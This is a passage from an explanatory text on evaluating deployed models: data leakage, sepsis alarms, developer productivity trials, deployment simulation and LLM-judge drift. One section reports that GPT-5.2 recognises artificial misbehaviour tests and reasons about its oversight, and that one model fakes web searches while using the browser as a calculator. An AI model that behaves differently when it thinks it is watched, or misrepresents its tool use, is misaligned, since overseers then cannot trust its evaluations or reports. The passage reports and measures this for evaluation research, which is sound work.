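When the tests were compared within each configuration, the random split gave a median score advantage of 14 percentage points over the new-device test and 41 points over the new-person test. The random split and the new-person test both used data from the original campaign. The gap between the random split and the return visit was larger, at about 65 points, based on the medians in the table.

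The random split scored so high mainly because the test data were almost copies of the training data. The researchers cut each recording into overlapping windows. When windows of 700 measurements start one measurement apart, neighbouring windows share 699 values. A random split puts one neighbour in the training data and the other in the test data. When the researchers increased the spacing between starting points from 2 measurements to 100, the random-split score fell by a median of 0.26, although part of that drop came from having less training data. The online shop would make the same mistake if it put some messages from a conversation in its calibration set and tested the judge on the rest.

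The random split inflated the scores and also changed the order of the configurations. Sixteen of the 112 configurations used an input that failed in every test. Among the other 96, a configuration's rank in the random split had almost no relation to its rank with a new device (a rank correlation of −0.05, where 1 is the same order) or a new person (−0.11). The ranks with a new device and a new person agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.82.

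One cause was information about the phone's tilt. Adding it raised scores in the random split for the most informative types of input, but lowered them when the phone or the person changed. Tilt probably helps a model recognise a particular walk, which raises scores in a random split because the model is tested on the same walk. *What Do Learned Models Measure?* (Žliobaitė, 2026) makes the general point that models with similar test errors can have learned to measure different things, a difference that shows only when conditions change. Ceiling effects probably contributed too, since configurations that nearly all score close to 1 can differ only slightly.

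The evidence on ranking is narrow because the 112 configurations used only eight types of input. Across those eight types, the data rule out strong agreement between the random-split ranking and the later rankings, but not moderate agreement.

### What the return visit measured

Only 42 of the 95 locations were still accessible at the return visit. In the original campaign, the models with the best type of input had scored 0.66 with a new person. Across all 95 locations, they now scored 0.19, an apparent loss of 47 points. Half of that loss occurred because a model cannot get a location right if nobody visits it. On the 42 accessible locations, the models scored 0.42, so at most 23 points of the loss can reflect a real change in the magnetic signals. Those 23 points also include errors in the test, because workers had removed the original markers and the researchers had to reconstruct their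 positions from plans.

Leaving out the closed locations creates a different error, because the score then does not penalise models for assigning readings to them. Some models assigned more than 40% of their readings to closed locations. Platte and colleagues therefore report this share next to the score.

A user receives one trained model, not the average of many, so the same configuration was trained repeatedly to see how much its scores varied. Over 77 trainings, one configuration had a mean score of 0.33, compared with 0.01 expected from guessing (p ≈ 10⁻¹³). Yet 34 of those trainings produced models that always named the same location and scored 0.0003. The other 43 scored between 0.07 and 0.75. The 5% quantile, the score that at most 5% of trainings fall below, was therefore also 0.0003, far below the guessing level. This configuration passes a rule based on the mean but fails one that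 requires the 5% quantile to be at least five times the guessing level.

This matters most to a team that retrains a model regularly and releases it without a full test, because a team that tests the exact model it is about to release would notice a collapse straight away. The quantile also doesn't reflect rare failures. In another configuration, 8 of 282 training runs scored about 0.70 instead of 0.94, but the quantile stayed at 0.93 because these were fewer than 5% of the runs.

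The worst result seen is a valid 95% lower bound for the quantile only when there are at least 59 training runs, by the reasoning behind the rule of three.

For the configuration chosen for release, the 5% quantile after 34 months was 0.39, more than 16 times the guessing level for 42 locations. It easily passed the researchers' rule, but guessing is a low standard for a device meant to help lost people. In the models tested on the return visit, about half of the readings were within one segment (nominally 25 metres) of the true position, and half of the wrong readings were at least four segments away. Retraining changed the score very little. The score depended more on which locations happened to be accessible, which gave it an uncertainty of about ±0.08.

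On the return visit, one person walked through one mine twice. The researchers repeated the first three stages in a second mine, a former uranium mine, and again found that scores fell with each stage, but they did not go back years later. The study is good evidence that a random split can badly mislead, but weak evidence about how much any other system's scores will fall in three years.

### A sepsis alarm in American hospitals

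In 2018 Epic Systems, which makes software for patient records, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals adopted it. Researchers usually judge such a model by the area under the curve. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than one without it, so guessing gives 0.5.

According to *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, Epic reported an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis model, based on three sites. Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) then examined 38,455 hospital stays in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* and found an AUC of 0.63. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* reports, from earlier research on admitted patients, that the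 model caught 33% of sepsis cases at the usual alarm settings and that 12% of its alarms were correct.

*Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* (Jercich) reports that Epic disputed the 2021 study. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, a member of the research team says that Epic's analysis was not wrong but defined sepsis using billing codes, which the team considered too imprecise to be useful to hospitals and patients. Part of the gap between the study's 0.63 and Epic's figures may therefore come from the different definitions of sepsis rather than from the hospital.

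Later studies found that the first version did no better on average, but that its performance varied widely. The meta-analysis combined results covering more than 900,000 cases and found an average of 0.65. It attributes 99.7% of the variation between results to real differences rather than chance. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* notes that outside estimates ranged from 0.47 to 0.83. The model therefore did about as well as Epic had reported at some sites and was useless at others.

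Epic released a second version in 2022 and reported areas under the curve of 0.83 to 0.86 at three sites. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports areas of 0.82 to 0.92 at four health systems, based on 227,091 patient visits. This time, the model performed about as well in the field as Epic had reported, or better. That may be partly because each site had first adjusted the model to its own past patients, but no site ran the unadjusted model for comparison. The first version, which ran in the background at the same time, scored 0.65 to 0.84.

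A model with a good area under the curve still raises many false alarms when sepsis is rare. Wong and colleagues set the alarm threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of the sepsis cases counted in the study.

| Site | Area under the curve | Visits with sepsis | Share of alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 4.1% | 13% |
| Oregon | 0.85 | 6.4% | 26% |
| Emory | 0.90 | 3.5% | 25% |
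| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 1.8% | 20% |

MetroHealth's model has the highest area under the curve, but Oregon's alarms are more often right because sepsis is over three times as common there. MetroHealth's model wrongly flags only 4% of patients without sepsis, compared with 12% at Oregon, but patients without sepsis make up 98% of MetroHealth's visits. Out of 10,000 visits, it correctly flags about 108 and wrongly flags about 390. To catch the same 60% of sepsis cases, the sites needed alarm thresholds from 14 to 37 on a scale of 100, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could catch a very different share of cases.

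The figures also depend on what the researchers counted. They left out patients who developed sepsis in the first hour before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the model's scores in those cases. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases, so catching 60% of the rest amounts to 42% of all cases. The table also counts each visit once, but the model produces a new score every 15 minutes. When the researchers judged each score by whether sepsis followed within four hours, Michigan's area fell from 0.82 to 0.75.

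### Faster on paper, slower at work

Software that assists people is often judged by whether they get more done. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) cites laboratory experiments in which AI tools shortened set programming tasks by 21% and 56%. The paper's own study, carried out at METR, tested AI tools on real work. Sixteen experienced developers listed 246 tasks that they wanted to do in large software projects they knew well. After the developers had described a task, the researchers randomly decided whether they could use AI on it. The developers mostly chose the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet.

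Average task time was 19% longer when AI was allowed than when it was not (95% interval: 2% to 39%). Before the study, the developers expected AI to save 24% of their time, and afterwards they still believed it had saved 20%. Surveying them would therefore have led to the wrong conclusion that AI sped up their work.

An AI tool can score well on benchmarks and still slow developers down. Suppose a task takes two hours by hand, and instructing the tool and checking its work takes 50 minutes. If the result is usable 60% of the time and the developer otherwise starts again by hand, the average time is 50 + 0.4 × 120 = 98 minutes. At 35%, the average rises to 50 + 0.65 × 120 = 128 minutes. Solving a third of all tasks unaided is impressive, but such a tool would slow down anyone who tried it on every task. The developers in the trial could choose when to use AI, so their slowdown also suggests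 that they misjudged when it would help.

METR's review of AI-written patches showed that the share of usable results can be well below the share that passes a test. But neither that review nor the trial by Becker and colleagues shows that the benchmark scores were wrong. A benchmark measures what an agent completes alone under fixed tests, while the trial measured how quickly people worked with an AI tool. Becker and colleagues say they do not conclude that AI tools are useless in other settings or that later models would also slow developers down. Of 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, they found evidence for five, evidence against six, and no clear answer for the other ten.

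### When people avoid the control group

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools and 57 developers, ten of them from the first study. METR (2026) reports that with AI, returning developers took 18% less time on tasks (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and new developers took 4% less (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero change. METR thinks AI probably did speed developers up by early 2026, but calls its data very weak evidence of how much.

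Many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them by hand, and one completed none of the tasks assigned to be done without AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made this worse. Some developers also ran several AI agents at once and found it hard to say how long each task had taken.

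Random assignment makes the two groups comparable only among the tasks that people submit. Suppose a developer has ten equally long tasks, and AI would save 5% of the time on six of them and 40% on the other four. The true average saving is 19%. If the developer holds back two of the four tasks where AI helps most, the trial will find a saving of about 14%, however many developers take part. METR therefore believes its estimates probably understate the true speedup. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) recalculates the result with assumptions chosen to favour large effects and gets a 20% speedup, which its author presents as an exploration, not a best guess.

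METR is considering shorter and better-paid experiments, or having each developer do all their tasks either with or without AI. The second option would stop developers from picking which tasks to include, but even more people might refuse to join, and the estimate would be less precise because there are far fewer developers than tasks.

### Tests that models recognise

Unlike a sepsis alarm, a language model can often detect that a conversation is a test, and it may behave better as a result, which biases the score.

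In the OpenAI paper *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues measured this in three ways for GPT-5.2. They asked a separate copy of the model whether a conversation was a test, searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was being tested, and looked for "metagaming", which is reasoning about how the model is overseen. The last column of the table covers two groups of tests for misbehaviour, one for scheming and one for cheating on tasks.

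| Measure | Real use | Replayed real conversations | Artificial tests for misbehaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called a test when asked | 5.4% | 5.1% | about 100% |
| Reasoning states that it is a test | 0.018% | 0.007% | 1.2% to 27% |
| Metagaming | 0.12% | 0.08% | 62% to 76% |

The first row overstates the problem, because a model that can identify a test when asked may not think about it otherwise. On SWE-bench, the copy identified every conversation as a test, mostly from obvious signs such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py", but the model never stated in its reasoning that its alignment was being tested. The other two rows are more worrying. The researchers' monitors judged that reasoning about being tested affected the model's decisions more often in the artificial tests than in replayed conversations.

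### Replaying real conversations

The middle column of the table comes from a method that OpenAI calls deployment simulation. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, cut each one off after a user message, and have the new model write the next reply. They then use model judges to measure how often the replies show each kind of misbehaviour. If the company releases the model, the researchers apply the same judges to real conversations with it and compare the two rates. Because the inputs are a random sample of real use, they are not selected to provoke failures and contain few signs that the model is being tested. OpenAI notes that many of its older tests also use real conversations, but those tests typically focus on known problems.

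Williams and colleagues tested the simulation method on several releases in the GPT-5 series. For GPT-5.4, they fixed their predictions for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates, though they had updated the method after the release. Across the releases, they compared how well the simulation and OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts predicted whether a misbehaviour would become more or less common. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation was right in 12 of 13 cases and the difficult prompts in 7 of 13, which is close to chance.

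A much simpler forecast, that every rate would stay where it was for the previous model, did nearly as well overall as the simulation. It was more accurate for 9 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4, and the simulation's average error was no lower. The simpler forecast benefited from the fact that many rates had hardly changed. The simulation was more accurate in 8 of the 11 cases with large changes, but nobody knows before a release which rates will change, so a developer cannot decide in advance to use the simulation only where it works best.

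Predicted and real rates were strongly correlated (0.91 on a logarithmic scale), but because misbehaviours range from very rare to fairly common, forecasts can rank them correctly and still miss individual rates by a wide margin. Most forecasts were within a factor of two to five. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, and the real rate was 35.2, 21 times as high.

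To find the cause, the researchers replayed users' real conversations with GPT-5.4. This removed any difference in the inputs, but the largest errors remained. They came from differences between the simulation and the live system, such as how the software generated replies and handled tools. With a perfect copy of the live system, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

Engineers can improve a copy of deployment conditions more easily than they can predict what users will ask. Copying those conditions is harder for agents, whose next step depends on files and services outside the conversation. In a test on coding work by OpenAI's staff, a second language model simulated the tools' responses. At first, a model asked to tell real from simulated work mistook the simulation for real work in 12% of pairs. This rose to 49.5% when the simulator also had the original conversation,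 a copy of the code and records of earlier tool responses, close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable. The researchers had tuned the simulator against this kind of check, so the simulation may be less realistic by other measures.

The comparison with real rates can't reveal mistakes the judges make in both sets of conversations, simulated and real. If the judges overlook half of all deceptive replies in each set, the forecast will look perfect, but both rates will be half the true one. The sample also excludes business customers, users who don't allow their data to be used to improve models, and conversations with attached files. It will probably miss rare disasters too, since a failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has only about a 10% chance of appearing in a sample of 1 million.

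Outsiders usually can't see a company's conversations, so OpenAI suggests that they use public collections instead. Williams and colleagues tried WildChat, a set of conversations from 2023 and 2024 that users had agreed to make public. Forecasts from it were off by an average factor of 2.4, compared with 1.8 for recent private data. The forecasts correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more often in 64% of cases. An outside auditor could use such forecasts to get a rough idea of which problems are common, but not to check a company's figure closely.

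### Randomised tests on live customers

An online randomised test can show how customers react to the assistant's replies, which replayed conversations can't because they stop after one reply. If the shop tests a new version this way for a month, with 5,000 independent conversations per version and a resolution rate around 80%, the standard error of the difference in resolution rate is 0.8 percentage points. If the shop reads the outcome from its refund and order records, the result doesn't depend on a judge's error rates. The shop should randomise by customer, not by conversation, because a customer who meets both versions may carry habits from one to the other.

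Customers may also behave differently at first because something is new. Suppose the new version leads by 6 points in the first week and by 1 point in every later week. A two-week test finds an average lead of 3.5 points, but the average over a year is only about 1.1. The interval around 3.5 can be very narrow even though the early lead will not last. To detect this, the shop can plot the difference between versions against the time since each customer first encountered the new version. New customers are a useful comparison because they have not used the old version.

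The outcomes that matter most are often slow to appear. A company can see within a day whether a customer asks again, but a missing refund may lead to a complaint only two weeks later, and a lost customer may take months to notice. If the new version falsely promises refunds, fewer customers will ask again that day, which will look like an improvement in a short test. Quick outcomes can also change without any gain in quality. Becker and colleagues criticize earlier field experiments for counting lines of code, since AI tools may write longer code that does the same thing.

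The two halves can also affect each other. If the new version passes more customers to human staff, the queue grows and customers with the old version wait longer too. The comparison then understates the harm that a full launch would do.

### Signals from the few who respond

How misleading user feedback is depends on who leaves it. Suppose 80% of 10,000 conversations end well, and 2% of satisfied customers and 10% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating. That gives 160 positive and 200 negative ratings, so only 44% are positive. If a new version asks for a rating at the end of friendly conversations and 4% of satisfied customers respond, the share of positive ratings rises to 62%, even though the assistant solves no more problems than before. Randomly assigning customers to versions doesn't remove this error, because the new version changes who responds.

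An evaluator who knows why some outcomes are observed and others aren't can correct for the missing ones. This is called the selective labels problem when an earlier decision determines which outcomes anyone observes, as when a bank learns only whether the people it lent to repaid. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) addresses selective labels together with a change in the inputs. One form of its solution divides w(x), the frequency ratio from ordinary reweighting, by the probability that the outcome of such a case was observed.

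Suppose half of the shop's conversations are long, and the assistant fails in 30% of long ones and 10% of short ones. The true failure rate is 20%. Out of 1,000 conversations of each kind, staff checked half of the long ones and a tenth of the short ones, and found 150 failures among 500 long conversations and 10 among 100 short ones. The raw failure rate is 160/600, or 27%. Weighting each long case by 2 and each short one by 10 gives (300 + 100)/2,000, which is the true rate of 20%.

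If only a quarter of next month's conversations will be long, w(x) is 0.5 for long conversations and 1.5 for short ones. The estimate becomes (150 + 150)/2,000 = 15%, which is again the true rate. Ulichney and Coston tested their full estimator, which adds a prediction of the model's errors, on hospital records. It came closer to the true error than methods that correct only one of the two problems.

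The correction works only if, among conversations with the same recorded characteristics, the choice of which to check is unrelated to the outcome. If staff checked conversations in which the customer sounded angry, but nobody recorded the anger, the weights will be wrong and no one will be able to tell from the data. Ratings nearly always fail this requirement because customers decide whether to rate a conversation based on how it went, so ratings cannot replace a random sample.

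### What field studies cannot show

A field study can measure performance precisely at the sites it covers and still leave performance at a new site very uncertain. In the newer sepsis study, each of the four health systems had an interval of about 0.01 on either side of its result, but the results were 0.82, 0.85, 0.90 and 0.92, with a standard deviation of 0.046. If we treat the four as random draws from a normal distribution, a 95% interval for a fifth site is 0.87 ± 3.18 × 0.046 × √(1 + 1/4), or roughly 0.71 to 1. A hospital considering the model would learn more from a modest sample of its own patients than from another 100,000 visits at the same four sites.

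Some labels are permanently missing because Wong and colleagues counted a case as sepsis only if staff had ordered cultures and given antibiotics. Patients whose sepsis nobody treated therefore don't appear as cases that the model missed. The alarm may also create labels. If it prompts a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, the patient is more likely to meet the definition, and the alarm then looks correct. The share of patients with sepsis did not change after the new model went live, which is reassuring, but the missed and added cases could have cancelled out.

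The system can also change while researchers are studying it. Williams and colleagues found that the rate of a typical kind of misbehaviour varied more during one model's life than from one model to the next, partly because OpenAI kept adjusting the instructions it gives its models. A rate measured in the first month may therefore not hold in the third, and only continued monitoring would show the change. Studies can also take years to appear. The first large outside test of Epic's second version came out about four years after its release. By August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations using that version, but more than 100 others were still using the first.

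## How to tell a change in the system from a change in its grader

Suppose the online shop's model judge grades every conversation, and one week the share it passes falls from 90% to 84%. The assistant may have become worse. Customers may have started asking harder questions, which the assistant handles as well as before. Or the company that supplies the judge may have replaced it with a newer version.

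The score alone can't show which of the three explanations is right. The shop's lenient judge accepts every good conversation and half of the bad ones, so a score of 84% normally means the assistant now resolves 68% of conversations instead of 80%. But if a new version of the judge accepts only a fifth of the bad ones, the score is also 84% when the assistant still resolves 80%. In that case the judge has improved, and the shop may mistakenly withdraw an assistant that works as well as before.

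### What happens when a judge's version changes

Replacing a judge can change scores substantially. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 977 Portuguese practice essays for a Brazilian national exam on a scale from 0 to 1,000. The models included five pairs of an older and a newer model from the same provider, and average scores shifted in every pair, by as much as 133 points. A school that switched judges between two year groups could have seen a decline of that size even if the students wrote equally well. Adjusting the new judge's scores using a set of human-graded essays removed the false decline almost entirely.

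The models' correlation with human scores was a poor indicator of such differences. It was between 0.47 and 0.56 for all 12 models, yet the harshest and the most lenient differed by 219 points on average. A correlation doesn't change when a judge takes the same number of points off every essay. Regrading the same essays with both versions of the judge is a much better check. Twenty essays were enough to detect four of the five shifts, and detecting the smallest took about 100.

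All the models ran on one cloud platform, so some of the shifts may come from the software that served them. One model also became unavailable halfway through the study, so a team can't count on being able to keep using an old judge.

Many teams expect a newer judge to be stricter. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, tested this with three pairs of openly available models, which they could keep fixed. The judges scored summaries of machine-learning research proposals. The last column of the table shows how many proposals in the old judge's top 30% dropped out of the new judge's top 30%.

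| Change of version | Average score, in standard deviations | Top proposals replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.5 to 3.6 | 0.33 higher | 37% |
| Gemma 3 to 4 | 0.11 lower (may be chance) | 39% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 to 3.2 | 0.45 higher | 59% |

Two of the three newer judges were more lenient, which refutes the general rule but gives little basis for predicting the effect of the next update. The judges also ran at a temperature of 0.6, so some of the changes at the top of the ranking are ordinary random variation between runs.

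The Mistral result is the most worrying. The new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score and replaced 59% of the top proposals, not far below the 70% that a random draw would have replaced. Its written comments were still specific to each proposal, and when asked only to list defects, it still found more in flawed proposals than in clean ones. A monitor that tracks the average score would have recorded an improvement. The scores didn't bunch together this way when the same model reviewed code, and rewording the instructions partly fixed the problem.

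Zhang and Yang explain these outcomes with a simple model of a judge. The score of an output is

s = g(w·z + b)

where z stands for the judge's assessments of qualities such as soundness and novelty, w for the weight it gives each of them, b for its general leniency, and g for a rising function that turns the result into a score. If only b changes, the order of the outputs stays the same, and a team can convert old scores into new ones. If w changes, some outputs trade places. Two outputs with the same old score may now have different scores, so no conversion works and the team has to regrade the old outputs. If g becomes nearly flat, almost everything gets the same score and the team shouldn't use the judge at all.

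The audit for telling a change in the system from a change in its grader takes about 200 judge calls on outputs of known quality. The researchers set its thresholds after seeing part of their data, but it also gave the expected diagnosis on two later pairs of models.

A change in leniency matters less when a judge only picks the better of two answers, because it affects both answers. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), successive MiniMax models differed by at most 2.2 percentage points in how often they picked the right answer, and none of the nine differences was significant. But moving from a Qwen3 model with 1.7 billion parameters to one with 4 billion raised accuracy on one test from 46% to 62%. A team that relies on absolute scores, as the shop does, is still exposed to changes in leniency.

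### Anchor cases that only the judge can affect

The shop can find out whether its judge has changed by regrading conversations that cannot change. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, builds a monitoring method on this idea:

1. Before monitoring starts, people grade a fixed set of outputs, called anchors. The judge grades them too, and the average difference between its scores and the human ones becomes the baseline.
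2. Once monitoring begins, the current version of the judge regrades one randomly chosen anchor for every five new outputs.
3. A running test compares these new differences with the baseline. The anchors and their human grades stay the same, so a lasting shift in the average difference must come from the judge.
4. A separate running test looks for a fall in the scores of new outputs. A cheap judge grades all of them and a stronger judge grades a random 30%, and prediction-powered inference combines the two.
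5. If the anchor test raises an alarm before the system test, or within a set number of outputs after it, the verdict is that the judge has changed. If the system test raises an alarm and the anchor test stays quiet for that long, the verdict is that the system has changed.

The anchor test takes priority because scores from a judge that has changed are poor evidence that the system has changed. If both have changed, the method reports only the change in the judge, and the shop has to recalibrate the judge before learning anything about the assistant.

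### A test that allows constant checking

An ordinary test at the 5% level has a 5% chance of a false alarm each time someone runs it. A dashboard that repeats the test after every new grade can run it hundreds of times, which makes at least one false alarm much more likely. When Li repeated a common test this way on a moving window of recent anchor grades, the test raised false alarms in 75% of simulated runs in which nothing had changed.

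Li's tests work like a series of fair bets instead. The shop's lenient judge disagrees with staff on 10% of the anchors at the start, because it accepts half of the 20% that are bad. The shop takes an imaginary stake of 1 and bets that disagreements have become more common. Each disagreement multiplies the stake by 2.8, and each agreement multiplies it by 0.8. If the judge has not changed, the average multiplier is

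0.1 × 2.8 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 1

so the stake neither grows nor shrinks on average. The chance that it ever reaches 40 is then at most 1 in 40. If the chance were higher, the shop could stop playing at 40 and make a profit on average, which is impossible in a fair game. Mathematicians know this as Ville's inequality. It covers the whole future of the bet, so the shop can look at the stake as often as it likes.

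The judge might also start to disagree less often, so the shop places a second bet, multiplying its stake by 0.4 after each disagreement and by 1.067 after each agreement. The shop raises an alarm when either bet's stake reaches 40, which keeps the total chance of a false alarm at or below 5%.

Suppose a new version of the judge disagrees with staff on 30% of the anchors. The logarithm of the first stake then grows by an average of

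0.3 × ln 2.8 + 0.7 × ln 0.8 = 0.15

per anchor. It has to reach ln 40, or 3.7, which takes about 24 anchors, or 120 new conversations at one anchor for every five. The improved judge from the opening example disagrees on only 4% of anchors. This is a smaller change, and the second stake needs about 146 anchors, or 730 conversations, to reveal it. Li's method places a pair of bets for each grading criterion and adjusts their size to the results so far.

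### How often the method blamed the right part

Li tested the method on about 1,500 assistant responses and about 1,500 summaries, all with human ratings. The simulated runs used 200 anchors. Each run had 1,200 outputs, and the change came after the first 300. The table shows how many of 60 runs ended with the correct verdict, that the judge had changed, and the median delay after the change.

| Change to the judge | Assistant responses | Summaries |
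|---|---|---|
| Another model, mostly a little more lenient | 60 of 60, after 498 outputs | 50 of 60, after 555 outputs |
| Same model, stricter instructions | 57 of 60, after 370 outputs | 60 of 60, after 205 outputs |

Li calls the first change a silent version update, but it replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash, a smaller model. The change is also easy to attribute correctly, because the system test detects only falling scores. A more lenient judge can hardly trigger that test, so the method had little opportunity to wrongly attribute the change to the system.

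The stricter instructions are the real test, because they lower the scores of new outputs as well. Counting another 60 runs in which the system got worse at the same time, the method wrongly blamed the system for assistant responses in 10 of 120 runs. That was with a waiting period of 300 outputs after a system alarm. With a period of 50, it was wrong in 29. The longer wait delays the news when the system really is at fault. For summaries, none of the 120 runs went wrong with the longer wait. (The paper gives this as 240 out of 240, which doesn't match its own table.)

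The number of anchors matters just as much. In a test with an artificial drop in the judge's scores, Li used only 50 anchors and regraded one for every 20 outputs. The system alarm usually went off first, and the method wrongly attributed the drop to the system in 48 of 60 runs on assistant responses. A team that adds only a few anchors to a sensitive monitor may therefore get confident verdicts that are mostly wrong.

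The method was less good at detecting a decline in the system itself, which it caught in 41 of 60 runs for responses and 56 of 60 for summaries. Li simulated the decline by inserting poor outputs that the cheap judge overrated, so these figures describe a difficult case. This configuration cost about 64% as much as having the strong judge grade everything. A version that cost 21% as much missed most of the declines.

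The simulations read each judge's score for an anchor from a stored file, so the score never changed. A live judge can give the same anchor different scores on different days. A baseline from a single round of grading will therefore be slightly off, and a test that runs indefinitely will eventually flag this error as a change in the judge. The shop can reduce the problem by grading every anchor several times at the start.

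Anchors can also mislead about how much a change matters. In the study by Zhang and Yang, the new Gemma judge was 0.30 standard deviations stricter on specially chosen proposals but only 0.11 stricter on a broader collection. The shop can learn from an anchor alarm that its judge has changed, but it needs recent conversations to find out how far its weekly score has moved. Li's test also tracks only average differences, so it could miss a judge that ranks outputs differently without changing the average.

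### Separating the assistant from its customers

In Li's method, a verdict against the "system" can mean that the assistant got worse or that the questions got harder. The method tests each topic separately, so a rush of questions about a difficult topic doesn't set off an alarm if the assistant handles that topic as well as before. But an alarm can still go off if the questions within a topic become harder.

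The shop can separate the two by keeping a fixed set of old customer questions and having the current assistant answer them again.

| What the judge grades | What can change the score |
|---|---|
| Old conversations with staff grades | The judge |
| New answers to old questions | The judge or the assistant |
| New conversations | The judge, the assistant or the customers |

If the score for old conversations stays steady while the score for old questions falls, the assistant has become worse. If only the score for new conversations falls, the customers' questions have probably changed. The other possibility is a fault in the live system that the repeated questions don't reproduce, such as the differences in tool handling that caused the largest errors in OpenAI's replayed conversations.

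### Checking a calibration on a changed system

A judge can become misleading without changing. Suppose the shop gives its assistant new instructions and the replies become longer and more apologetic. If the judge overrates such replies, the score rises, and the anchors won't expose the error because they contain only old replies.

In *Causal Judge Evaluation* (2025), Landesberg and Narayan propose a way to catch this. The evaluator first collects trusted labels for a small share of the current system's outputs and fits a curve that converts a judge's score into the expected label. If outputs that the judge scored 8 out of 10 had an average label of 0.7, the curve assigns 0.7 to every output with that score. The curve can also account for reply length. The judge then scores the new system's outputs, and the evaluator converts those scores with the curve and averages the results.

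Before trusting this average, the evaluator collects 50 to 200 trusted labels for the new system's outputs and computes the residuals, which are the labels minus the curve's predictions. By simple arithmetic,

true average = average prediction + average residual

where all three averages cover the new system's outputs. The prediction is therefore unbiased only if the average residual is zero. If the labels show that it isn't, the method declines to state a level for the new system until the evaluator has recalibrated. It may still rank the system against others when the bias is too small to change the order.

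Suppose the curve predicts that a new version of the shop's assistant resolves 78% of conversations. Staff grade 100 of them and find that 66% went well, while the curve's average for the same 100 is 78%, so the average residual is −12 points. If individual residuals have a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error is 4 points. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation, and the shop should not report 78%.

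It could instead report 66% by adding the average residual to the prediction, which is essentially prediction-powered inference with fresh labels. Landesberg and Narayan prefer to recalibrate, because adding one number corrects only the average and leaves the predictions for particular kinds of conversation wrong.

Passing the check is weaker evidence than failing it. With a standard error of 4 points, the shop has at least an 80% chance of noticing a bias only if the bias is about 11 points or more. A calibration that is off by 5 points will usually pass. A shop that wants to catch a 5-point error needs about 500 labels, which alone give a fairly precise answer.

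### What the calibration achieved

Landesberg and Narayan tested their method on 4,961 prompts from Chatbot Arena. Five systems, one of them instructed to be unhelpful, answered every prompt. GPT-4.1 nano was the cheap judge, and the trusted labels came from GPT-5, which cost 16 times as much. The results therefore show how well a cheap model can substitute for an expensive one, but not how well either agrees with people.

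With trusted labels for 5% of the outputs, the method put 99% of the pairs of systems in the right order. Its average over all sample sizes and label shares was 94%, compared with 91% for the raw judge, so ranking was evidently not the raw judge's main weakness. Calibration did more to improve the estimates of each system's score, reducing the typical error from 0.083 to about 0.025 on a scale from 0 to 1. The raw judge's 95% intervals never contained the true value, while the best calibrated intervals contained it about 95% of the time.

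The residual check passed three of the four systems not used to fit the curve. It failed the unhelpful one, which the curve overrated by 0.31. An error that large is easy to detect, so the experiment provides little evidence of how well the check detects the subtler biases of a normal update.

The reported saving is a factor of 14 for five systems. If a call to the cheap judge costs 1 unit and a call to GPT-5 costs 16, grading everything with GPT-5 costs 5 × 16 = 80 units per prompt. Using the cheap judge for all five systems and GPT-5 for 5% of one system's outputs costs 5 + 0.05 × 16 = 5.8 units, a saving of about a factor of 14. That total doesn't include any GPT-5 labels for checking the other four systems. Adding 200 for each would reduce the saving to a factor of about 10.

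A separate experiment confirmed the tradeoff between precision and robustness that theory predicts. The method's error was less than a third of Rogan-Gladen's when the calibration and test data had the same share of good outcomes. But when that share was 30% or 70% in the calibration data and 51% in the test data, the method was off by 0.14 and Rogan-Gladen by less than 0.01.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

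Anchors and calibration checks both need people, or at least a trusted grader, to label outputs. Some methods are designed to work without labels for the new data.

The most direct way to estimate accuracy without labelling new conversations uses the system's confidence. Suppose the assistant is right in 90% of the conversations where it reports 90% confidence, and in 60% of those where it reports 60%. If it reports 90% confidence in 400 of 1,000 new conversations and 60% in the rest, its estimated accuracy is 0.4 × 90 + 0.6 × 60 = 72%. A variant called average thresholded confidence uses old labelled data to choose a cut-off. If accuracy on the old data was 80%, the cut-off is the confidence level that 80% of the old answers exceeded, and the estimate is the share of new answers above it.

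Both versions assume that a given level of confidence corresponds to the same accuracy as it did on the old data. Suppose customers ask about a recalled product, and the assistant answers from an outdated product page. It may report 90% confidence but be right only 40% of the time. The estimated accuracy then stays high no matter how many of these questions arrive.

Other methods use agreement between models. Suppose three models each answer yes or no to whether a customer is entitled to a refund, with accuracies a₁, a₂ and a₃. If their errors are independent, models 1 and 2 agree when both are right or both are wrong, so their rate of agreement is

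c₁₂ = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)

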